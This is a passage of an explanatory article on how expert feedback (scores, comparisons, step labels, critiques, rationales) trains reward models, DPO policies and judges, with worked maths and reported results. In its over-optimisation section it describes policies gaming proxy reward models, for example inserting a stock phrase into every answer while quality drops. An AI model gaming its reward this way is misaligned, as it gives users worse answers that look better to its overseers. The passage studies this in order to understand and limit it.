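| Pairwise choice | B is better than A | A reward model learns to score B above A, or the policy trains on the pair directly |
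| Pairwise choice with strength | B is much better than A | The same, with the strength built into the loss |
| Ranking | C, B, D, A, from best to worst | The developer splits it into pairs |
| Step labels | "Yes, that's fine": negative | A reward model learns to judge each step |

A score can be interpreted on its own, since a low score marks answer A as bad even if nobody has seen answer B. But Fernandes and colleagues point out that reducing a complex output to one number can be a hard and ill-defined task, and that two outputs of similar quality often get the same number. Comparisons don't require that number. They also avoid differences in how people use a scale, since a strict pharmacist and a lenient one can give the same answers different scores but both prefer B to A.

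A developer can collect both scores and comparisons. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that judge answers about images, used experts hired through Surge AI at $250 an hour. The experts marked each of two responses as correct or incorrect, then chose the better one or called them equal. The benchmark excludes pairs for which three experts gave three different verdicts or most of them called the responses equal.

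### The Bradley–Terry loss

Training a reward model on scores is ordinary regression. If the pharmacist scored a response 2 and the model predicts 4, the loss is the squared error, $(4-2)^2 = 4$.

A comparison contains no number to predict, so the developer needs an assumption about how quality turns into choices. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Give each response a reward $r$ and a strength $e^r$, and assume that a response wins a comparison in proportion to its strength. The probability that B beats A is then

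$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B} + e^{r_A}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}} = \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Training looks for rewards that make the experts' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the negative logarithm of each probability. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

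$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model gives B 1.2 and A 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the probability that the pharmacist prefers B is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If she had preferred A, the probability of her choice would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training raises the score of the response she chose relative to the other. Once the difference reaches 3, the probability of her choice is 0.95 and the loss is only 0.05, so this pair has little further effect on training.

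The loss depends only on the difference between rewards. Adding 100 to every reward would leave it unchanged, so a reward of 1.2 doesn't mean that B is a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the responses written by people averaged zero, which at least gives the scale a reference point.

The formula also assumes that every response has one true quality and that disagreement is noise around it. If 69% of pharmacists prefer B, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.8. If half of them prefer a strict answer on principle and half prefer a practical one, the best-fitting gap is zero, the same as if none of them had a preference. Some developers record real ties. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes averaging the loss over both possible winners in such cases. With the rewards above, this gives a loss of 0.77. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards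 are equal.

### Turning a ranking into pairs

A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Each response pairs with the $K-1$ others, and multiplying $K$ by $K-1$ counts every pair twice. For example, the ranking C, B, D, A contains six pairs: C over B, C over D, C over A, B over D, B over A and D over A.

Those six pairs contain less information than six separate judgments. Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, but six independent choices have 64 possible outcomes, 40 of which include a contradiction such as C over B, B over D and D over C. A single error can also affect several pairs. If the pharmacist misses the false sentence in answer A and ranks A first, all three pairs that include A are wrong.

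Ouyang and colleagues at first shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset. The reward model overfitted within a single pass, because it saw each response in $K-1$ different pairs, eight in a ranking of nine. They then kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their losses:

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The sum runs over all the pairs in the ranking, and $\binom{K}{2}$ is another way to write $K(K-1)/2$. Training on a ranking's pairs together solved the overfitting. It also saved computation, because the reward model had to process each response only once. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that without the averaging, prompts with more responses would dominate training. A ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's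 annotators ranked responses to roughly 33,000 prompts, which yields at least 198,000 pairs, but they made far fewer independent judgments than that.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can skip the reward model because the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which starts from the same kind of RL objective as InstructGPT's, with a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in place of the SFT model. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

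$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

It takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

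The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a formula that contains only the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

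At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the probability of answer B and halving that of answer A lowers the loss to 0.63.

DPO removes the separate reward model and the RL stage but keeps the pharmacist's comparisons and the Bradley–Terry assumption about them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reported results similar to or better than those of existing methods, including PPO-based ones, with almost no tuning.

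The simplification leaves the developer without a ready-made scorer for new responses. Standard DPO also generates no responses during training, so the data never includes the policy's new mistakes. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall even as the policy becomes less likely to produce answer B, as long as answer A becomes unlikely even faster.

### Scores and preferences on the same responses

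For years, public datasets contained either scores or comparisons, collected on different prompts, so researchers couldn't tell which made better training data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both on the same responses. Annotators hired through Scale AI scored each of two responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, or marked both responses as invalid.

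Three to five people usually judged each pair. The team averaged the three most similar verdicts, then discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. Because this filtering removed disagreement, it necessarily raised agreement between annotators, from a kappa of 0.49 to 0.88. It probably also removed many of the close calls for which an expert's judgment would be most useful.

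Wang and colleagues tried three losses on the preferences. The first is the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which ignores how strong the preference was. The second subtracts a margin of 1, 2 or 3 from the difference in rewards, depending on that strength. The third multiplies the plain loss by the same number, as if the pair appeared in the data one, two or three times. If the preferred response has a reward of 1.2, the other has 0.4, and the preference is "much better" (a 3), the three losses are 0.37, 2.31 and 1.11. They then tested each reward model on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

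| Training data and loss | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scores for helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Scores on all five dimensions | 92.4% |
| Preferences, plain loss | 91.5% |
| Preferences, strength as a margin | 91.5% |
| Preferences, strength as a multiplier | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness scores first, then preferences with the multiplier | 93.7% |

Scores and preferences did about equally well as long as the loss made good use of preference strength. Combining them did best, and a further adjustment of the model's parameters raised the result to 94.1%. The two kinds of record overlap heavily, with a correlation of 0.90 between preferences and differences in helpfulness score. But in 45.5% of pairs with the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one response, which could not be seen from the scores alone.

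Scores are more convenient than comparisons for filtering data, because a developer can keep every response above a fixed threshold. The best Bradley–Terry model, which was trained on comparisons, gave RewardBench responses rewards from −33.5 to 2.65, so no threshold would have had a clear meaning.

Wang and colleagues also used the data to train policies, starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On Arena Hard, a test in which GPT-4-Turbo judges the responses, the starting model scored 55.7 and the best DPO version 52.9. PPO reached 58.6, and a different RL algorithm, REINFORCE, reached 85.0. The team concluded that training on newly generated responses matters. That may be right, but the methods also differed in their training data. The reward model used in RL was trained on the scores as well as the preferences, whereas DPO used only the preferences. The gap between the two RL algorithms was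 also far larger than the gap between PPO and DPO. Because a language model judged the responses, the results don't show which ones people would have preferred, including professionals such as pharmacists. The annotators also worked on everyday prompts, not professional questions.

Later work has tried to learn more from each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained a reward model on preference strength, which it inferred from agreement between annotators. The model matched one trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on RewardBench using about 30% fewer pairs, which saves money when the annotators are lawyers or doctors paid by the hour. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) warns that the field's focus on pairs may have led developers to neglect scores. Wang and colleagues' 93.0% result supports that concern.

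### Expert and lay preferences

A natural way to test what expertise adds would be to have pharmacists and general annotators compare the same pairs of responses, train one model on each group's choices, and ask a new panel of pharmacists to judge both models. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this.

*ResponseRank* has the data that comes closest to allowing a comparison between a model trained on the more expert workers' judgments and one trained on the rest. It used MultiPref, a dataset of 5,323 prompts and 227 workers in which four workers with differing expertise judged each pair. However, the reported experiments pooled the workers' judgments to study preference strength and didn't make this comparison.

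*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* claims that existing reward models and automatic metrics already often outperform non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality annotations can improve them further. If so, a developer gains little by buying more lay judgments. Experts' judgments may not be good enough to help either, and for many professional questions nobody has measured whether they are.

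Ouyang and colleagues ran an experiment with a suitable design, though they used only general annotators. They divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. A developer could repeat this with pharmacists as the held-out group. But if pharmacists and general annotators agree on 90% of pairs, two reward models could have nearly the same overall accuracy and still score answers like A, whose faults are hard for a lay reader to see, differently. The developer should therefore report accuracy separately for the pairs on which the groups disagree.

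### What a score leaves out, and over-optimisation

A reward model trained only on the pharmacist's score of 2 out of 7 for answer A could learn to penalise false claims about interactions, short answers, or any answer that states a dose. It needs many other scores to distinguish between these. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a "compression spectrum" of training methods, with full written critiques at one end and preference training, which reduces a judgment to a single number, at the other.

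An ambiguity in the scores can do little harm when a reward model only predicts them, but a lot once a policy is trained against that model. Suppose "ask your doctor" appears in most of the good answers in the data and few of the bad ones. A reward model could predict most scores from that phrase. The policy would then learn to add it to every answer, even one about how to open a child-proof bottle. The reward would keep rising as the answers got worse, which is called over-optimisation.

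In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of overoptimisation. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so in place of human judges they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

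The team used two methods of optimisation. One was RL with PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far each method had moved the responses from the original policy by KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm in the drift penalty that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the change in gold score closely followed

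$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly over-optimisation reduces it (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight). For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. By $d = 4$ the whole gain is gone. The team worked out the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

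Some of the shortfall comes from measurement error. If a proxy score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, and both vary equally, then a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average. But in this model, true quality still rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues observed a fall, so something more must have happened, such as the policy producing unusual text on which the proxy was badly wrong.

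Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peak gold scores. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance, though this threshold may well differ for newer reward models, which start from much more capable language models. At five minutes each and Mercor's reported average of $111 an hour, 2,000 comparisons would cost about $18,500. In this experiment, a drift penalty had the same effect as stopping RL earlier, although the team warned that this could depend on their settings. The penalty didn't improve the trade-off between drift and gold score.

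DPO is also prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for the policies' tendency to write longer responses didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They argue that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data adds slightly less than the one before. They also argue that a developer should let the policy drift further only as the data grows, roughly in line with that logarithm. In tests with 600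 to 300,000 comparisons, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain for the smallest reward model. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the results support steeply diminishing returns more strongly than they support the exact formula. The trend also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

Their dataset was very unlike one from a typical expert project. They took 300 comparisons from each prompt and made larger datasets by adding prompts, so the smallest covered just two prompts. A team of pharmacists would compare a few answers to each of many prompts, and might see returns diminish more slowly.

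In all three studies, the judge was a model, and optimising against an imitation of it eventually made the judge's scores fall. The studies leave open when the decline would begin with human experts, who make different errors. Experts might also fail to notice it for a while if the policy learns to sound convincing. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

### Labels on each step

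A developer can recover some of what a single score leaves out by asking labellers to judge each step of a response. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did this for mathematics at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Labellers marked each step of model-written solutions as positive, neutral or negative. The instructions defined a neutral step as one that is correct and reasonable but does not advance the solution. Elsewhere, the paper describes neutral as a label for ambiguous steps.

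To qualify, each labeller had to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and the team inserted more such questions during the work. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues mention the screening test but no mathematical qualifications, although later papers, including *MM-PRM* (2025), describe the labellers as experts.

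To avoid wasting labels on obvious failures, the team chose solutions with wrong final answers that the current reward model scored highly. For nearly all the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step. Under that rule, a pharmacist labelling answer A would stop at "Yes, that's fine" and never record that the dose was right.

The team used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole solution, so three steps at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30 score 0.28. For comparison, an outcome reward model was trained only on whether the final answer was right. The team then used each model to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. The process model's choices were correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, its choices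 were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for a majority vote on the final answer.

Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the step labels alone may not explain the gap. To compare the labels fairly, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller models on identical solutions, and the models trained on step labels did better at every dataset size. But the large process model, not people, supplied the labels for that comparison and for the finding that choosing convincing wrong solutions made labels 2.6 times as efficient. The experiment doesn't show how much human labellers' extra mistakes and fatigue would reduce the advantage. The team also didn't train a policy with RL on the step scores.

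Developers have since largely tried to avoid paying for step labels. *MM-PRM* describes the main alternative, Monte Carlo estimation. From a given step, a model completes the solution many times, and the share of completions that reach the correct answer becomes the step's score. If six of eight succeed, the step gets 0.75. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a manual check of 450 such labels led to 46 corrections, about 10%. The people checking were reviewing existing labels, which probably made them less likely to object.

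A language model can also label the steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) takes this approach with models that search for information before answering. The research team checked 50 sequences of steps and agreed with the labelling model 84% of the time. In a separate check by a stronger model, agreement was high on final answers (a kappa of 0.82) but barely above chance on intermediate reasoning (0.12). The paper attributes the low agreement on reasoning to the subjectivity of judging whether a step adds anything useful.

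*VersaPRM* (2025) extended step labels beyond mathematics with synthetic data. Its guidelines class a step as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. This rule is questionable in medicine or law, where a correct statement can rest on an obscure source. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces learned step judges with checks written as code, because a policy can exploit the judges' errors, as it can with any other reward model.

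Code checks and Monte Carlo estimation need something a computer can verify. The ramipril question has no final answer to match, so a developer would still need a pharmacist, or a model imitating one, to label the steps. Even then, a negative label on "Ibuprofen does not interact with ramipril" shows where the error is without explaining what the interaction does or what the patient should do.

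## Written critiques

A critique is free text about what is wrong or right in a particular response and why. It can show where an error is and explain it. The pharmacist's critique of answer A quoted the false words, "does not interact", and explained why they are false. She could also suggest a fix, such as "Tell the patient to check with a doctor or pharmacist first."

The expert also confirmed that the dose was correct, so a revision should keep it. Her score of 2 out of 7 included none of this information. She had to find the fault before she could score the answer, so writing it down takes fairly little extra time.

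A critique contains no number, so the losses for scores and comparisons can't use it. The developer needs another way to turn the text into a change in the model. The developer can have the model revise its answer and then train it to imitate the revision, train the model to write critiques itself, or train a judge on experts' reasons. Developers also turn comments into rubrics and show critiques to human raters to help them spot errors.

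Critiques of bad answers are probably the best use of the pharmacist's time. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025), a language model rated the informativeness of 20,000 critiques by another model on a five-point scale. Half the critiques were of wrong answers, and these scored about 0.65 points higher, a gap that their length didn't explain. But the score depended on whether a critique identified the specific error and suggested a correction, which is hard to do when the answer has no error.

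### Revising the answer and copying the revision

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, set out a simple way to train on critiques. For answer A, it would work like this:

1. The pharmacist writes her critique.
2. A language model receives the question, answer A and the critique, and writes several revised answers.
3. A scoring function picks the revision that best follows the critique.
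4. The developer fine-tunes the original model to produce that revision when it sees only the question.

The last step is ordinary SFT, and it uses neither answer A nor the critique. The pharmacist only has to write a few sentences to get a better target text than the model would have written unaided.

In the 2022 experiment, the researchers themselves wrote critiques of 100 summaries of Reddit posts. A version of InstructGPT wrote 20 revisions of each summary, and the team kept the one whose embedding (a list of numbers representing a text's meaning) was most similar to the critique's. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries and 35% for InstructGPT. With only 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of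 about 5 points, so the lead over the model trained on unrevised summaries could be due to chance.

The same group repeated the work on a larger scale in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023). For each of 5,000 posts, annotators hired through Surge AI compared two summaries, criticised the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary of their own. Data collection and evaluation together cost $40,000.

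Embedding similarity no longer worked, doing no better than a random choice among the revisions. The team instead asked a language model whether each revision had improved on the original in line with the critique, and used its probabilities for the answers "Yes" and "No" as a score:

$$R = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the revision scores 0.75. Choosing the revision with the highest score, averaged over five wordings of the question, beat a random choice 56% of the time. Choosing the longest revision beat a random choice 65% of the time, which suggests that the human judges preferred longer summaries.

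| Source of the summary | Preferred to the annotators' own summaries |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-001, which wrote the summaries for criticism | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on those summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 | 50.8% |

Training a model to copy revisions seems to have worked about as well as training it to copy the annotators' own summaries. Revisions scored 2.4 points higher, but each figure has a standard error of 1.7. Any lead is surprising because the annotators' summaries were better written, and Scheurer and colleagues think that revisions are easier for a model to imitate. The last row comes from a separate evaluation, and its method also used the comparisons and 64 attempts per post, so most of that jump didn't come from the critiques.

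The critiques improved the revisions only modestly. When the team told the model to improve a summary without any critique, people preferred the result to the original 59.4% of the time. With a critique, they preferred it 63.9% of the time, and choosing the best of five revisions raised this to 69.1%. Even the chosen revisions addressed the critique's main point only 57.4% of the time. So a revision of answer A could add a useful line about paracetamol, keep the false claim about ramipril, and still go into the training data. A developer could ask the pharmacist to approve each revision, which takes much less time than writing one.

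With only 100 critiques, the later version of the method did worse than text-davinci-001, although the 2022 version had beaten that kind of model. The team suspects this is because its own earlier critiques often described what the improved text should contain, while the hired annotators' critiques were more varied. If so, developers should tell experts to explain how to fix the text as well as what is wrong with it.

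In 2022, only the largest GPT-3 model could use critiques reliably. Smaller models have since improved, and researchers have used revisions in reinforcement learning (RL). *Critique-GRPO* (2025) tested RL-trained models on questions they had failed in all four attempts. Critiques helped the models solve some of these questions, even when the models were told only whether their answer was right. Those critiques came from language models or automatic checks, mostly on questions with a known answer, so the result doesn't show how much comments from a human expert, such as a pharmacist, would help.

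### Training the model to write the critique

Fine-tuning on revisions teaches the model a better answer but not why the old one was bad. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which also trains the model to produce the explanation.

They tested it on agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many turns, often by using software tools. In the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench, the agent serves a simulated customer while following company policy. In WebShop, the agent must find and buy a product that meets a customer's requirements. The expert was a language model, Gemma 4 31B, and no person wrote critiques.

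The student (the model in training) first attempted each training task 16 times. The expert then reviewed every turn. If it judged an action wrong, it wrote one sentence in the first person explaining the mistake, followed by the action the student should have taken. Each turn became a training pair of context $q$ and target $y$:

$$(q, y) = \begin{cases} (h,\ a) & \text{if the action was right} \\ (h \circ a \circ \rho,\ c \circ \tilde{a}) & \text{if the action was wrong} \end{cases}$$

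Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ the student's action, $c$ the critique and $\tilde{a}$ the corrected action. The fixed message $\rho$ tells the student that its action was a mistake and asks it to explain the error and act again. The operator $\circ$ joins texts.

In the ibuprofen case, the context would contain the patient's question, answer A and the message about a mistake. The target would be something like "I said that ibuprofen doesn't interact with ramipril, but it can make ramipril work less well and harm the kidneys", followed by a corrected answer. The SFT loss counts only the tokens in the target, so the model isn't trained to write answer A. After training, the model receives no such messages and doesn't have to criticise its own answers.

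Correct actions count for a tenth as much as wrong ones in the loss. Zeng and colleagues found that leaving them out still lowered one student model's success rate by 7.1 points. This is presumably because most turns in a real conversation don't follow criticism.

To find out what the critique added, the team trained each student on the same mistakes in four ways. "Action only" removes the mistake from the context and trains on the corrected action, while the other three versions leave the mistake there. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

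| Task and student | Before training | Mistake, then critique and correction (CAFT) | Mistake, then critique | Mistake, then correction | Action only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 49.3 | 49.7 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 | 52.1 |
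| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 55.9 | 54.6 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 59.2 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 59.6 |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 58.9 | 54.8 | 37.1 | 31.6 |

CAFT beat action-only training in all eight cases, by 8.4 percentage points on average. Without Nemotron's 27.3-point gain on WebShop, the average falls to 5.6. The smallest gain, 1.4 points on WebShop's 100 test tasks, amounts to one or two purchases.

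Training on critiques alone also beat training on corrections alone in every case, by 5.0 points on average (3.1 without Nemotron on WebShop). This may seem odd, because these students never trained on the right action for the turns they got wrong, but a critique often implies that action. A student that learns to write "I skipped the required verification" has learned that verification comes first and may apply that to other orders and customers, while the corrected action alone fits only one conversation. Zeng and colleagues don't claim to know why critique targets help, and leave a theory to future work.

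Language models tend to repeat what they have just read, so keeping a mistake in the context can lead them to make it again. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured this in small agents that had made a failed tool call. With the call and its error message in the transcript, all six models became more likely to make the same call again. When the models always chose the most probable token, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. CAFT's students showed no such harm, and on average, keeping the mistake and training on the correction worked slightly better than removing the mistake.

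#### What the expert needed to know

Unlike the students it criticised, Gemma 4 31B could see the reference actions, the grading criteria and the simulated customer's hidden instructions. When Zeng and colleagues withheld this information on τ²-Bench, the three smaller students' success rates fell by 7.5 points on average. Two of them then did worse than students trained only on the corrected actions of an expert that had the information. When the expert had the information, replacing its detailed instructions with minimal ones lowered success rates by only about 2.7 points.

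A pharmacist has no answer key for a patient's question, but her training and reference books may serve the same purpose. The finding suggests spending money on the patient's medical record and a good drug interaction database before longer guidelines, though nobody has tested this with people.

#### Critiques compared with copying the expert

An alternative to critiques is to train the student to copy a strong expert's own successful attempts. On WebShop, the three smaller students trained this way completed 15–19% of tasks, fewer than before training, while CAFT brought them to 59–65%. The students trained by copying had learned to search for products but not when to buy one, so they kept searching until they ran out of turns.

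On τ²-Bench, copying expert attempts did better than CAFT for Gemma 4 E2B (50.4% to 46.6%) and Gemma 4 E4B (53.8% to 52.1%), but worse for Nemotron (53.3% to 60.3%). An equal mixture of expert attempts and CAFT data did best for the two Gemma students, at 53.7% and 60.1%. Expert attempts are off-policy, so they rarely include the student's own mistakes, and the critiques may have made up for this.

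A second full cycle, with fresh attempts and critiques, improved every student's results on WebShop, by 5.3 points on average. On τ²-Bench, it helped the two small Gemma students but lowered the results of the other two, by 4.0 points for Gemma 4 31B. In a separate test with Nemotron, RL starting from the CAFT model ended about 5 points higher on unseen tasks than RL starting from the original model or from one that had copied the expert.

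The table also includes runs with Gemma 4 31B as the student. In those runs it critiqued its own attempts with access to the answer key, and still improved by 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.9 on WebShop. The same model also simulated the τ²-Bench customers and helped grade the results, which could have favoured students that had learned its phrasing.

A team of human experts would produce messier data than Gemma did. The prompts made Gemma write one sentence in the first person, in the student's own format, and it reviewed every turn of thousands of conversations. People get tired, and they write at different lengths. The experience of Scheurer and colleagues with hired annotators suggests that differences in length can matter a lot. A specialist also costs more than $100 an hour, so a developer would have to choose which turns the specialist reads.

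### Training a judge on experts' reasons

A developer can instead use the pharmacist's reasons to train a judge, a grader that compares two responses and gives a verdict. The judge can then supply the reward in RL. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge using reasons that people had written. Their data came from HelpSteer3-Preference, in which each comparison includes a rationale of one or two sentences. A pharmacist's rationale might read "B is better because A wrongly rules out an interaction."

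The usual way to train a judge model ignores the rationale. The model writes its reasoning and a verdict, and reinforcement learning gives it a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the person's choice and 0 otherwise. If the person chose B over A and the model picks B because it is shorter, the whole text is rewarded, including the bad reason.

Hong and colleagues used self-distillation, in which one model plays both student and teacher. The student sees the question and the two responses and writes its judgment. The teacher sees the same material plus the rationale. It doesn't write anything, but at each position in the student's text it gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

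$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\ \|\ \pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the judgment, $s_t$ is everything before token $t$, $z$ is the rationale, and KL is the divergence between the two sets of probabilities. If the student is about to write "The most important criterion is brevity" and the teacher, having seen the pharmacist's reason, expects "accuracy", the loss is high at that very word. The student learns to pick the right criterion without needing the rationale later.

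In a sample of 102 judgments, the words that named and defined criteria made up 16.7% of the text but accounted for 44.4% of the total divergence. The rationale therefore had the most effect on how the judge chose and defined criteria.

Sometimes the rationale makes the teacher more certain of one word. At other positions it makes the teacher less certain, as when the student was set on judging a story by its originality and the teacher spread its probability over several words to do with accuracy. Hong and colleagues suspect that certainty encourages the student to memorise particular phrases. They measured the change at each position as

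$$\Delta H_t = H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) - H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big)$$

where $H$ is entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly. They then ignored the 70% of positions with the highest values. The table gives the accuracy of judges with 30 billion parameters on two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

| Category | Verdicts only | Rationales, all positions | Rationales, 30% of positions |
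|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 79.7% | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Focus (RewardBench 2) | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Both benchmarks overall | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

Rationales helped most where a judge has to decide what matters. The factuality category tests whether a judge puts accuracy above persuasive presentation, as it must to mark down answer A. Training on verdicts alone did better on mathematics and safety in RewardBench 2. Using all positions gave no overall advantage at this size, so the advantage of rationales over plain verdicts depended on the filtering. If the team chose 70% after seeing these scores, the 82.5% slightly overstates the method's performance. With 4 billion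 parameters, rationales helped even without filtering (77.7% versus 76.1%).

The judges also differed in their training signal. One received a single reward for each judgment and the other received a signal at every token, so some of the gain may come from the denser signal rather than from what the annotators wrote. The content of the rationales still seems to matter, because the smaller judge's overall accuracy fell from 79.0% to 77.7% when the team replaced the rationales with much longer rubrics generated by Claude Opus 4.8.

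Hong and colleagues used each of these judges to choose the best of eight pieces of creative writing by knockout, not to train a policy. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winners with reference texts. The pieces chosen by the judge trained on filtered rationales won 63.2% of these comparisons, against 55.6% for the judge trained on verdicts. Because a language model made the comparisons, writers might not agree with the results. The study also doesn't compare specialists' rationales with those of general annotators. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) distils longer feedback into a substitute grader, but it uses a language model as the expert.

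### When the critique is wrong

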